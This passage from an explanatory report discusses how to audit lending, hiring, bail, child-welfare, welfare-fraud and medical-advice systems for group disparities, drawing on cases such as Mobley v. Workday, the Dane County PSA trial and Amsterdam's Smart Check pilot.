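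Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, DC, and that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups sued in Massachusetts on 29 October. NCLC, which published the press release, is helping to represent the plaintiffs in the Massachusetts case.

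Much of the dispute concerns the credit statute's wording. Consumer Finance Monitor explains that the Fair Housing Act covers practices that "otherwise make unavailable" housing, which the Supreme Court read as referring to results, while the credit statute says only that lenders may not "discriminate against" applicants on certain grounds. NCLC replies that Congress modelled the credit law on *Griggs* and amended it several times without rejecting the effects test. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so neither the CFPB's new interpretation nor its old one gets special weight.

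On 7 August 2026, the FTC announced that it too would stop bringing disparate impact claims. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* notes that the agency will still bring disparate treatment cases under the credit statute. The FTC also agreed to modify some obligations in settlements with two car dealers and a person formerly associated with a third.

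Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The housing department has proposed withdrawing its detailed disparate impact rules, but Consumer Finance Monitor points out that this wouldn't overturn *Inclusive Communities*. The same approval gap could therefore support a federal disparate impact claim over mortgages but not over credit cards under the CFPB's rule.

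State law fills part of the gap. New Jersey has adopted disparate impact regulations that cover housing and lending, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that state law may still prohibit practices with discriminatory effects. In hiring, Illinois has barred employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Since October, Connecticut employers can't defend a discrimination claim by saying they relied on an automated tool. The state's civil rights commission may take an employer's bias testing into account, but testing doesn't guarantee protection. These laws may face federal opposition, because the executive order also tells the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate impact rules.

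### European law

EU law on indirect discrimination applies a similar test. If a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, the organisation must show that the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A rule is hard to defend as necessary if a less harmful one would work as well. The grounds covered vary by field. For example, protection against age discrimination is broader in employment than in lending.

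The AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes most systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers must test and document the systems and examine the training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups. The July 2026 amendments postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, but discrimination laws already apply to decisions made with AI.

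### New York City's mandatory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires some employers to publish disparity figures even if no one has sued them. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool each year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

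The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The law doesn't require results for age or disability, and auditors may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the people in the data. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and continue to use the tool.

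The median can be a poor substitute for the employer's real cut-off. In the earlier example of two groups with average scores of 700 and 660, the impact ratio at the median is 0.67 if the groups are equally large. It falls to 0.41 if the employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants. The rules also allow an audit to combine data from several employers, which can hide disparities in particular jobs, as it did in the Pymetrics data.

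Many tools are exempt because the law covers only those that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. An employer that treats a score as one of several equally important considerations doesn't need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets the test.

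Few employers have published audits or notices. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider can't tell whether the other employers were breaking the law, had no tool to audit, or had decided that their tool was exempt.

The city did little to check compliance. Mills reports that the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in an audit published in December 2025. The city's consumer department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city's helpline also misdirected three-quarters of the staff's test calls. The department has agreed to follow most of the comptroller's recommendations. Employers can face penalties of up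 to $1,500 for each day of unlawful use, but these deter few employers if the city rarely looks for violations.

#### Who chooses the auditor

Local Law 144 disqualifies auditors who helped develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the company being audited can still choose and pay the auditor. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to choose a favourable data set or comparison.

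An experiment in another field suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects whether they report truthfully. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some auditors worked under the usual system, in which the factory selected and paid them. The researchers assigned others at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. The second group was 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The experiment made several changes at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. A city could use the same arrangement for audits of hiring software.

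In a US lawsuit, a company may be able to withhold bias tests it ran to get legal advice. This protection may encourage companies to look for problems honestly, but it also lets them advertise that they test for bias and keep the results secret. Workday has done both in the best-known lawsuit over AI hiring software.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday's recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications in 2024, according to plaintiffs' figures that the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time, in some cases within hours.

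Derek Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs in Mobley v. Workday say could have indicated his race. Karvonen and Marks found that language models do infer race from colleges such as Morehouse, but the models they tested favoured those candidates. A cue that reveals an applicant's race doesn't show whether a particular system will favour or disfavour that applicant, so the plaintiffs need evidence about Workday's own tools.

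The court first had to decide whether someone could sue a software vendor for decisions about jobs at other companies. In July 2024, it allowed the claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). The judge rejected the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate. The EEOC had earlier supported Mobley, citing guidance on AI hiring tools that the agency later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

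In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to sue as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. Workday argued that federal age law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. The judge disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let the company appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The judge had also allowed claims under California law in June, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. One plaintiff claims that the software could infer illness from employment gaps or medical leave. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports that this claim survived and that the judge dismissed a late claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

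#### One practice or thousands

On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's arguments. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

The plaintiffs challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday says that two different companies built them on different data and that each customer decides whether and how to use them. The plaintiffs must show that a common practice caused the disparities, which is the first step of a disparate impact case, here on a large scale. Pooling applicants across jobs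 can hide or create gaps, so a sound analysis would compare applicants within each job and then combine the results.

Workday also says that most of the people who joined the group suing over age discrimination have no evidence that its AI features scored them. In their declarations, applicants to 112 employers that had switched on one of the features reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, as applicants to nearly 500 employers that hadn't. This is a good reason to question whether all these people belong in the group, but the matching outcomes are poor evidence that the software had no effect, because people who got the job had little reason to join the lawsuit.

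#### The evidence so far

The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) have struggled to get the data they need. When they asked for the group membership of people in the data used to evaluate Workday's models, the company replied that "no such data exists", and the Northern District of California accepted this. They also asked for Workday's internal bias tests. On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold the test data because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, note that Workday had published a fact sheet saying that it tests for bias, but the judge found that mentioning the tests didn't oblige it to reveal them.

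The judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records. Under Workday's contracts, the customers own those records, so the plaintiffs may have to subpoena each employer for them, as CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) explains. Some employers have told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead. Workday must still produce the workforce reports and related documents it prepared for federal agencies, since it uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

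The data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and Workday says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age or give an opinion on causation. An expert might be able to estimate ages from graduation dates or work histories, with the same risk of error as inferring race from surnames.

If the employers' records are disclosed, they could support a much better test than any available so far. An expert could compare how decisions changed at employers that switched on a feature with how they changed at employers that never did. Suppose the impact ratio for older applicants fell from 0.90 to 0.80 in the first group and stayed at 0.90 in the second. That would be evidence that the feature caused the drop, provided that nothing else changed at the same time, such as the kinds of jobs on offer.

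The expert would also need the scores and a record of when recruiters saw them. Workday says it makes no hiring decisions and that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject. If that is right, a gap in the final decisions could come from the scores, the recruiters' own judgement, or how recruiters responded to the scores.

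## Testing systems that advise a human decision-maker

Workday's defence illustrates a problem with testing any decision-support system, meaning software that scores, ranks or recommends while a person makes the final decision. An audit of the software alone tests its recommendations but not how people respond to them. It also misses any disparity that arises earlier because one group's cases are more likely to reach the system.

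### Even-handed advice, unequal decisions

Suppose a second lender has 1,000 applicants from each group, and 600 in each group would repay. Its software recommends approving 600 people in each group, of whom 540 would repay. The recommendations have the same selection rate (60%), true positive rate (90%), false positive rate (15%) and precision (90%) in both groups, so they pass every group comparison described so far. Loan officers see the recommendations and can override them.

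| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for approval | 600 | 600 |
| Recommended, but the officer rejects | 30 | 120 |
| Not recommended, but the officer approves | 100 | 10 |
| Final approvals | 670 | 490 |

The impact ratio is 1.00 for the recommendations and 0.73 for the decisions. Officers overrode 130 recommendations in each group, so an auditor who compared only the override rates would find 13% in both and miss the disparity. The auditor has to count overrides in favour of applicants separately from overrides against them.

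It is harder to tell whether the overrides were justified. An officer might have information that the software lacks, such as that an applicant has just lost a job. The lender will learn whether the 110 people approved against the software's advice repay their loans, but not whether the 150 people rejected against its advice would have done so.

Even the simple count requires the lender to store each recommendation with the final decision and record whether the officer saw the recommendation before deciding. Without these records, an auditor can measure the gap in final decisions but can't tell whether it came from the system's recommendations or the officers' judgment.

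### Seven stages at Barcelona Activa

Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, kept few such records. *Applied and Filtered*, the audit by Gemma Galdón-Clavell of the firm Eticas, covers about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from September 2017 to September 2022. Each vacancy went through seven stages:

1. An employer sends in the vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
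3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. TalentClue returns a set of profiles.
6. The analyst picks a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people and decides.

TalentClue's vendor did not disclose how the platform matches and ranks candidates, or the results of any fairness tests it had run. The agency's analysts could filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters or keywords they used, which candidates a search left out, or why an analyst passed over a profile.

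Despite the overall parity between men and women, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, compared with 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.786. In lower-paid jobs the ratio was 1.01. Comparing stages helps locate the source of some gaps. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. That drop came after the matching, which suggests the analysts caused it, though the order in which TalentClue listed the profiles could have influenced them. The data also contain no qualifications or work experience, so the audit can't rule out that the shortlisted men were better suited to the jobs.

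The audit also found that nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although this age group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Comparing selection rates could not have revealed this, because a group with no members in the data has no selection rate. Galdón-Clavell noticed the gap by comparing the candidates with an official labour survey. Older people may not have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the data.

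The evidence on non-binary candidates is much weaker because the data contain only 285 pairings for this group, possibly from far fewer people. Analysts shortlisted them 3.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for men, and the agency forwarded none of them to employers. But the agency forwarded Spanish candidates in only about 0.5% of pairings. At that rate it would have forwarded one or two non-binary candidates, so a count of zero is unsurprising.

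The gap between men and women in shortlisting shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. A lower overall rate tends to shrink a gap measured in points, but it doesn't fully explain the change, because the impact ratio also rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87, assuming there were about as many women as men each year. Galdón-Clavell argues for continuous monitoring on these grounds. An audit firm benefits from that conclusion, but the trend supports it, since an audit in 2017 would have failed a process that passed in 2022.

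### A randomised trial in Dane County

Researchers can isolate the effect of advice by choosing at random which cases the decision-maker receives it for. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, did this from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score for people who have just been arrested. The PSA uses a person's age and criminal history, but not race or sex, to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the person on a signed promise to return. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but showed it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit.

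Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed the first 1,891 cases. The judge granted signature bonds in 74.8% of cases without the PSA and 74.4% with it. The rate for each group, calculated from the paper's counts, changed more than the overall rate.

| Share given a signature bond | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
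| Women | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Men | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| White arrestees | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| Non-white arrestees | 72.7% | 73.7% |

Imai and colleagues report that the PSA appeared to widen the existing gap between women and men but had little effect on racial differences. They call the evidence suggestive. The gap between women and men grew from 5.5 to 12.0 percentage points, but the standard error of that change is about 4.5 points, so chance could explain it. The result for race is also uncertain, because with this many cases, the PSA would have had to change the racial gap by about 11 points for a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

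*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results. Court officials moved towards the recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crimes, the share given a signature bond fell from 58% to 45% when officials saw the PSA. But the trial found no significant change in missed court dates, new crimes, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the PSA was poor at telling risky people from safe ones in Dane County. They also estimate that bail decisions could change the behaviour of only about 5% of arrestees, in which case even an excellent score could do little to improve outcomes.

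#### Comparing errors that nobody can observe

A judge who demands cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it makes a false positive error, and the court never finds out. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that a randomised trial can still measure how algorithmic advice changes the number of these errors.

People who got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble are true negatives, and the court can count them. Because cases were randomly assigned to come with or without the PSA, both groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people is either a true negative or a false positive, so if the share of true negatives is one percentage point higher with the PSA, the share of false positives must be one point lower.

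In Imai and colleagues' data on new crimes, true negatives rose from 52.4% of cases without the PSA to 53.1% with it, so false positives fell by about 0.7 points. False negatives, people who got a signature bond and then committed a crime, fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Both changes are well within what chance would produce. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using a slightly updated version of the data, also found no significant improvement overall, by sex or by race. The calculation assumes that the PSA affects arrestees only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if, for example, a judge told people their scores and this changed their behavior.

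Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the court had followed every recommendation. When the judge decided without the PSA, the decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases, and the recommendation was usually harsher. Following the PSA automatically would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge's own decisions did. An auditor who measured only the PSA's error rates would therefore have overstated how often people in Dane County faced unnecessary cash bail.

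### Kentucky judges and the same recommendation

In Kentucky, judges' discretion widened a racial gap. Judges there already received a risk level for each defendant when, in June 2011, a new law began recommending that they not require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. The release rate for these defendants rose by 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation, according to the American Constitution Society (2018).

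Albright (2024), *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studies a reform that introduced recommendations to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It compares changes in bail for these defendants with changes for high-risk defendants, who received no such recommendation. The reform increased the share released without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the reform, judges treated Black and white defendants with low or moderate risk scores about equally. Afterwards, white defendants with these scores were about 10 points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail, although both groups had the same recommendation.

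Albright also calculated that, because Black defendants had higher risk scores on average, they would have been 3.3 percentage points more likely than white defendants to be assigned money bail even if judges had followed every recommendation. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so most of it came from how judges used the recommendations.

Most of the racial difference in the reform's effect arose between judges rather than within each judge's own cases. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendations, by about 4.1 points for every extra 10 points in that share. When Albright's analysis accounted for differences in how each judge responded, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. An auditor who tested judges one at a time could have cleared nearly all of them and missed the statewide disparity.

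The reform also required judges to consider the risk levels. Albright (2025), in a revised version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that judges had consulted them in about 80% of cases before the law changed. After adjusting for this, Albright estimates that the recommendations alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants close to the cut-off. The racial figures from 2024 don't include this adjustment, so they describe the effect of the whole reform.

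### When advice changes the outcome

When a lender rejects an applicant, no one learns whether the applicant would have repaid. In child protection, education and medicine, the decision can also change the outcome, because it is often meant to prevent the harm the software predicts. If the help works, the harm does not occur, and a correct warning looks like a mistake.

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that predicts which students will fail an exam, so that teachers can offer them tutoring. Suppose there are 100 boys and 100 girls, 40 of each would fail without help, and the model flags exactly those 80 students. Tutoring always works, but it clashes with the girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. All 100 boys pass, including the 40 flagged, so the model's false positive rate appears to be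 40% for boys. For girls it is zero, because all 40 flagged girls fail. The model therefore looks biased against boys, even though it correctly predicted which students would fail without help.

Coston and colleagues therefore define error rates by what would have happened without the intervention. If Y⁰ = 1 means that the harm would occur without help, and F = 1 means that the model flags the case, the counterfactual false positive rate is:

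Pr(F = 1 | Y⁰ = 0)

In the tutoring example, this is zero for both sexes. The counterfactual true positive rate and precision also replace the recorded outcome with Y⁰.

The auditor observes Y⁰ only for people who got no help. For everyone else the auditor has to estimate it, using two models built from past cases. One predicts the chance of harm without help, m(X), from a person's recorded data X. The other predicts the chance of receiving help, π(X). With T = 1 for people who got help and Y for the recorded outcome, the estimate for each person is:

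m(X) + [(1 − T)/(1 − π(X))] × [Y − m(X)]

For people who got help, T is 1 and the second part is zero, so the estimate is just the prediction. For people who didn't, the second part corrects the prediction using what actually happened, and gives more weight to those who were likely to get help but didn't. Suppose someone had a 30% predicted chance of harm and a 50% chance of getting help, but got none. If the harm occurred, the estimate is 0.3 + 2 × 0.7, or 1.7. If it didn't, the estimate is 0.3 − 2 × 0.3, or −0.3. Neither number makes sense as one person's risk, but the errors cancel out when the auditor averages over many people. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because the average is right in large samples if either of the two models is right.

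The method requires that the records contain everything that affected both the decision to help and the outcome. A child-welfare worker who hears panic in a caller's voice may act on it without writing it down, and no calculation can correct for that. The method also requires that every type of case had some chance of receiving no help.

#### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

Coston and colleagues applied the method to more than 30,000 calls to the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there decide whether to "screen in" a call, which opens an investigation of the family. The researchers built two models to predict whether someone would call about the child again within six months. They trained one in the usual way, on the recorded outcomes of all calls, and the other to predict the risk if nobody investigated.

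The usual model performed better than the second model in the usual evaluation. The second model also appeared badly calibrated by race, because workers investigated more of the calls about Black children and the investigations reduced the recorded risk. The doubly robust evaluation showed that the second model performed better and was well calibrated for Black and white children, and that the usual model underestimated the risk for both.

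The researchers also looked at children whom the county later removed from their homes. If each model screened in half of all calls, the usual model would have caught just over half of these children and the second model 73%. This is useful evidence, but removal is a decision by the same agency, so a model can predict it well partly by repeating the agency's habits. A repeat call is also only a rough sign of harm, since neighbours and teachers may report some families more readily than others.

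Coston and colleagues prove that a tool with equal ordinary error rates across groups can be expected to have equal counterfactual error rates only under strong conditions, such as people at the same risk being equally likely to get help regardless of group. In their experiments, a standard method for reducing disparity in the recorded outcomes increased disparity in the counterfactual outcomes.

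### Overrides in Allegheny County

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives county workers a risk score for each call. In 2022, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues analyzed four years of decisions and estimated that the gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children would have been 20% if workers had always followed the score. With workers free to disagree, the gap was 9%. Workers told the researchers that they considered the specific allegation and the family's situation, and made allowances for information the tool didn't have.

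County officials called the comparison hypothetical because they had never meant the score to decide cases by itself. Their objection is fair if the 20% figure is used to measure the tool's effect on families, since measuring that effect requires a comparison with what workers would have done without any score. But the figure does describe the advice, and if a county later pressed its workers to follow the score more closely, its results would move towards that figure.

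An earlier study of the same tool, by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, used a technical fault that had made the tool show some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding some high scores required a supervisor's approval. They evidently had information that let them catch some of the errors. This makes it more plausible that their overrides reduced the racial gap for good reasons, but doesn't prove it, because a wrong score caused by a fault may be easier to spot than one that is slightly too high for a whole group.

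People also disagree about which disparity to measure. A gap in screen-in rates may reflect more calls about serious danger in one group, and equal rates could leave some children unprotected. Whether a higher rate is favourable depends on what the agency does next, because an investigation can lead to help with housing or childcare, or to a family losing a child.

### Amsterdam's correction before the pilot

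Amsterdam tested a model for bias, corrected it, and then found a different bias when it tried the model on real applications. The city wanted the model, called Smart Check, to flag welfare applications that needed closer review for errors or fraud. In 2025, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the project. The model learned from past fraud investigations and used 15 inputs, which did not include nationality or sex.

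The first version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. The developers responded by reweighting the training data, which gives some past cases more influence than others. Suppose investigators had found problems in 60 of 100 past cases in one group and 40 of 100 in another. A simple version of this method would count each problem case in the first group as 50/60 of a case and each clean one as 50/40, so that problems make up half of the group's weighted total. Swapping the two weights does the same for the second group, so the model can no longer learn that one group has more problems. After reweighting, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants largely disappeared in the developers' tests.

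In the 2023 live pilot, the bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did but was no better at finding those that deserved investigation, and the city dropped it.

The published results don't establish why the correction failed. One possible reason is that the training data came from people whom officials had already chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered new applicants, so weights that balanced the first population might not balance the second. Chance could also have contributed, because few people in each group were wrongly flagged. The city was prepared to stop, and it learned of the problem because it measured the same disparities again in a pilot.

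### Language models advising on pain treatment

Hospitals are beginning to use language models to advise doctors. Pain treatment is an obvious place to look for disparities, because doctors have to rely on patients' own accounts, and US doctors have long undertreated pain in racial and ethnic minorities. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) ran paired tests in November 2026 on 17 models, some with more than one setting, for a total of 24 configurations.

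The researchers gave the models six cases of acute pain, which they had written with the help of an AI model. Most of the models also received 50 cases written by a clinician. Each case appeared with eight identities, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. One version stated the patient's race and sex, and the other gave a name instead. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended treatment. The researchers compared each answer with the answer for a white man with the same symptoms.

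A first attempt failed because the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models repeated it in 61% to 100% of their answers. A model that copies the rating cannot treat groups differently, so the researchers removed it from the cases.

The main study included 1,386 comparisons between identities, and none was statistically significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Under a correction applied within each model, six were significant, all in favour of Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with its reasoning mode on offered opioids to Black patients about 10 percentage points more often than to white men.

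Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changed its answer when they sent it the same case twice. The rate was higher when they changed the patient's identity, by a median of only half a percentage point.

The study can rule out large differences in pain ratings. In the clinician-written cases, all but one of the 238 differences were demonstrably smaller than a quarter of a point. The opioid results are less certain. In the six-case experiment with four models, differences of about 20 percentage points remained possible. More than half of the configurations tested on the clinician-written cases offered opioids to white men at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly have offered them more often to any other group. The three proprietary models were also small and dated from 2025, and all the tests used one style of prompt.

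Recommendations varied far more between models than between patients. For the same white male patients, the share of answers recommending a high dose ranged from 6% in one model to 93% in another. If a hospital with mostly Black patients bought a model that rarely recommends high doses, and a hospital with mostly white patients bought one that often does, Black patients would receive less pain relief even though both models could pass a paired test. An auditor would find this disparity only by comparing treatment across hospitals, much as Albright had to compare judges.

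No doctor took part in the study, so it tests only the model's advice, not how doctors would act on it. To test that, researchers could show doctors a model's recommendation for some patients and withhold it for others, as in Dane County, and compare how the recommendation changes treatment in each demographic group.

### Which tests carry over from credit and hiring

Paired tests work well when the system reads text, because the auditor can change a name or a phrase and keep everything else the same. They also work on people, if the auditor can give professionals invented cases that they believe are real. They are less useful for a score like the PSA, which uses only age and criminal record. Changing the name would not change the score, though it could affect how a judge responds to it.

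Counterfactual fairness works poorly for systems that allocate help. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) argues that it would be inappropriate to decide whether to investigate a child's safety based on the estimated risk the child would have faced as a member of another race. Coston and colleagues make the same point about a girl who is likely to fail an exam because her parents and teachers have neglected her education. She needs a tutor now, even though she might not have needed one if she had been a boy.

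Selection rates are easy to calculate for almost any system, but their meaning changes when selection is a burden. If a fraud model flags 2% of group A and 4% of group B, members of group B are twice as likely to face an investigation, yet the impact ratio for not being flagged is 0.98. The auditor should compare the rates at which each group bears the burden, as with rejection rates in hiring.

The system may also have no fixed pool of applicants. Suppose two groups have 10,000 children each, and a hotline receives 200 calls about group A and 600 about group B. If workers investigate half the calls in each group, the rates per call are equal, but children in group B are three times as likely to have their family investigated. The rate per call measures only the workers' screening, while the rate per child also reflects the choices of the people who call. An auditor should report both, because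 hotline workers can't control who calls, but the difference affects families whichever stage it comes from.

Error rates are the hardest metrics to apply to advisory systems, because measuring them requires an outcome that the decision has neither hidden nor changed. A welfare agency can investigate a random sample of unflagged applications and count the fraud the model missed. A child-welfare agency can't ethically ignore a random sample of alarming calls, so it has to rely on estimates like those of Coston and colleagues. Randomly withholding the model's advice is easier to defend, since the worker still handles every case, and it directly measures what the advice changes.

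Such trials need to be large because measuring whether advice changes the gap between two groups requires comparing four rates, each with its own sampling error. The 1,891 interim cases in Dane County were too few to do this reliably.

### Security screening and military targeting

Security screening has almost no true positives. Suppose an airport's software flags 1% of passengers in group A and 3% in group B, and one passenger in ten million is planning an attack. Practically everyone flagged is innocent, so the false positive rates are also 1% and 3%, and the auditor can measure them without outcome data. But the auditor can't estimate the true positive rate for either group, because there are too few attackers. The agency could claim that the extra searches of group B make flights safer, and no test of its records could confirm or refute this.

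Military software that suggests people or buildings to attack combines nearly all the difficulties of testing for group disparity. The people it assesses are whoever the sensors and informants happened to cover, rather than a pool of applicants. Records of their ethnicity, age or even sex may be missing. The label used to check a recommendation is especially weak, because whether a person was a fighter is often judged from the same intelligence that produced the recommendation, and a strike may destroy the evidence that would have corrected the label. If officers record the dead as fighters because the software identified them as fighters, the measured error rate will be low however many civilians the software selected.

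Equal error rates would also be a poor goal. The laws of war protect every civilian from deliberate attack, so misidentifying civilians equally often in two ethnic groups would not make a system acceptable.

Some tests remain possible before such a system is used. An auditor could take recorded cases in which independent investigators later established who was a civilian, and compare the software's error rates across groups. The auditor could also change one cue in a file, such as a man's age or the dialect of an intercepted message, and see whether the recommendation changes. To test the human review, the auditor could run an exercise in which officers review files, some with deliberately wrong recommendations. If officers reject the wrong recommendations less often when the person in the file belongs to a particular group, their review gives that group less protection.
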